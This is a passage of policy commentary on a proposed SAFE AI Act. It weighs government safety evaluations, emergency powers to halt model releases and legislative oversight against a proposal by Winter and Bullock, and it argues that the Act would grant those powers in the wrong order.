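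They reply that most of their proposals would help a government protect people without making it much better at threatening them. A good safety evaluation, for example, is hard to use against people. They would also rely on legislators to oversee the agencies, and they suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. These safeguards are weaker than they sound. An evaluation can give an official a respectable pretext for blocking a company, and Congress learned of the Anthropic letter from public reports. Even if an AI system reliably refused illegal orders, someone would have to decide which orders are illegal in disputed cases.

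Still, an evaluator that only tests and reports is less dangerous than an official who can stop a release. The SAFE AI Act would introduce these powers in the opposite order from the one Winter and Bullock recommend. The Secretary could halt models almost at once, while most of the law's other measures would start 18 months later. CAISI already tests some models, so the Secretary would have some information. But the Secretary would issue the first emergency orders when the government had the least evidence of its own and was least able to check a warning from a rival company.
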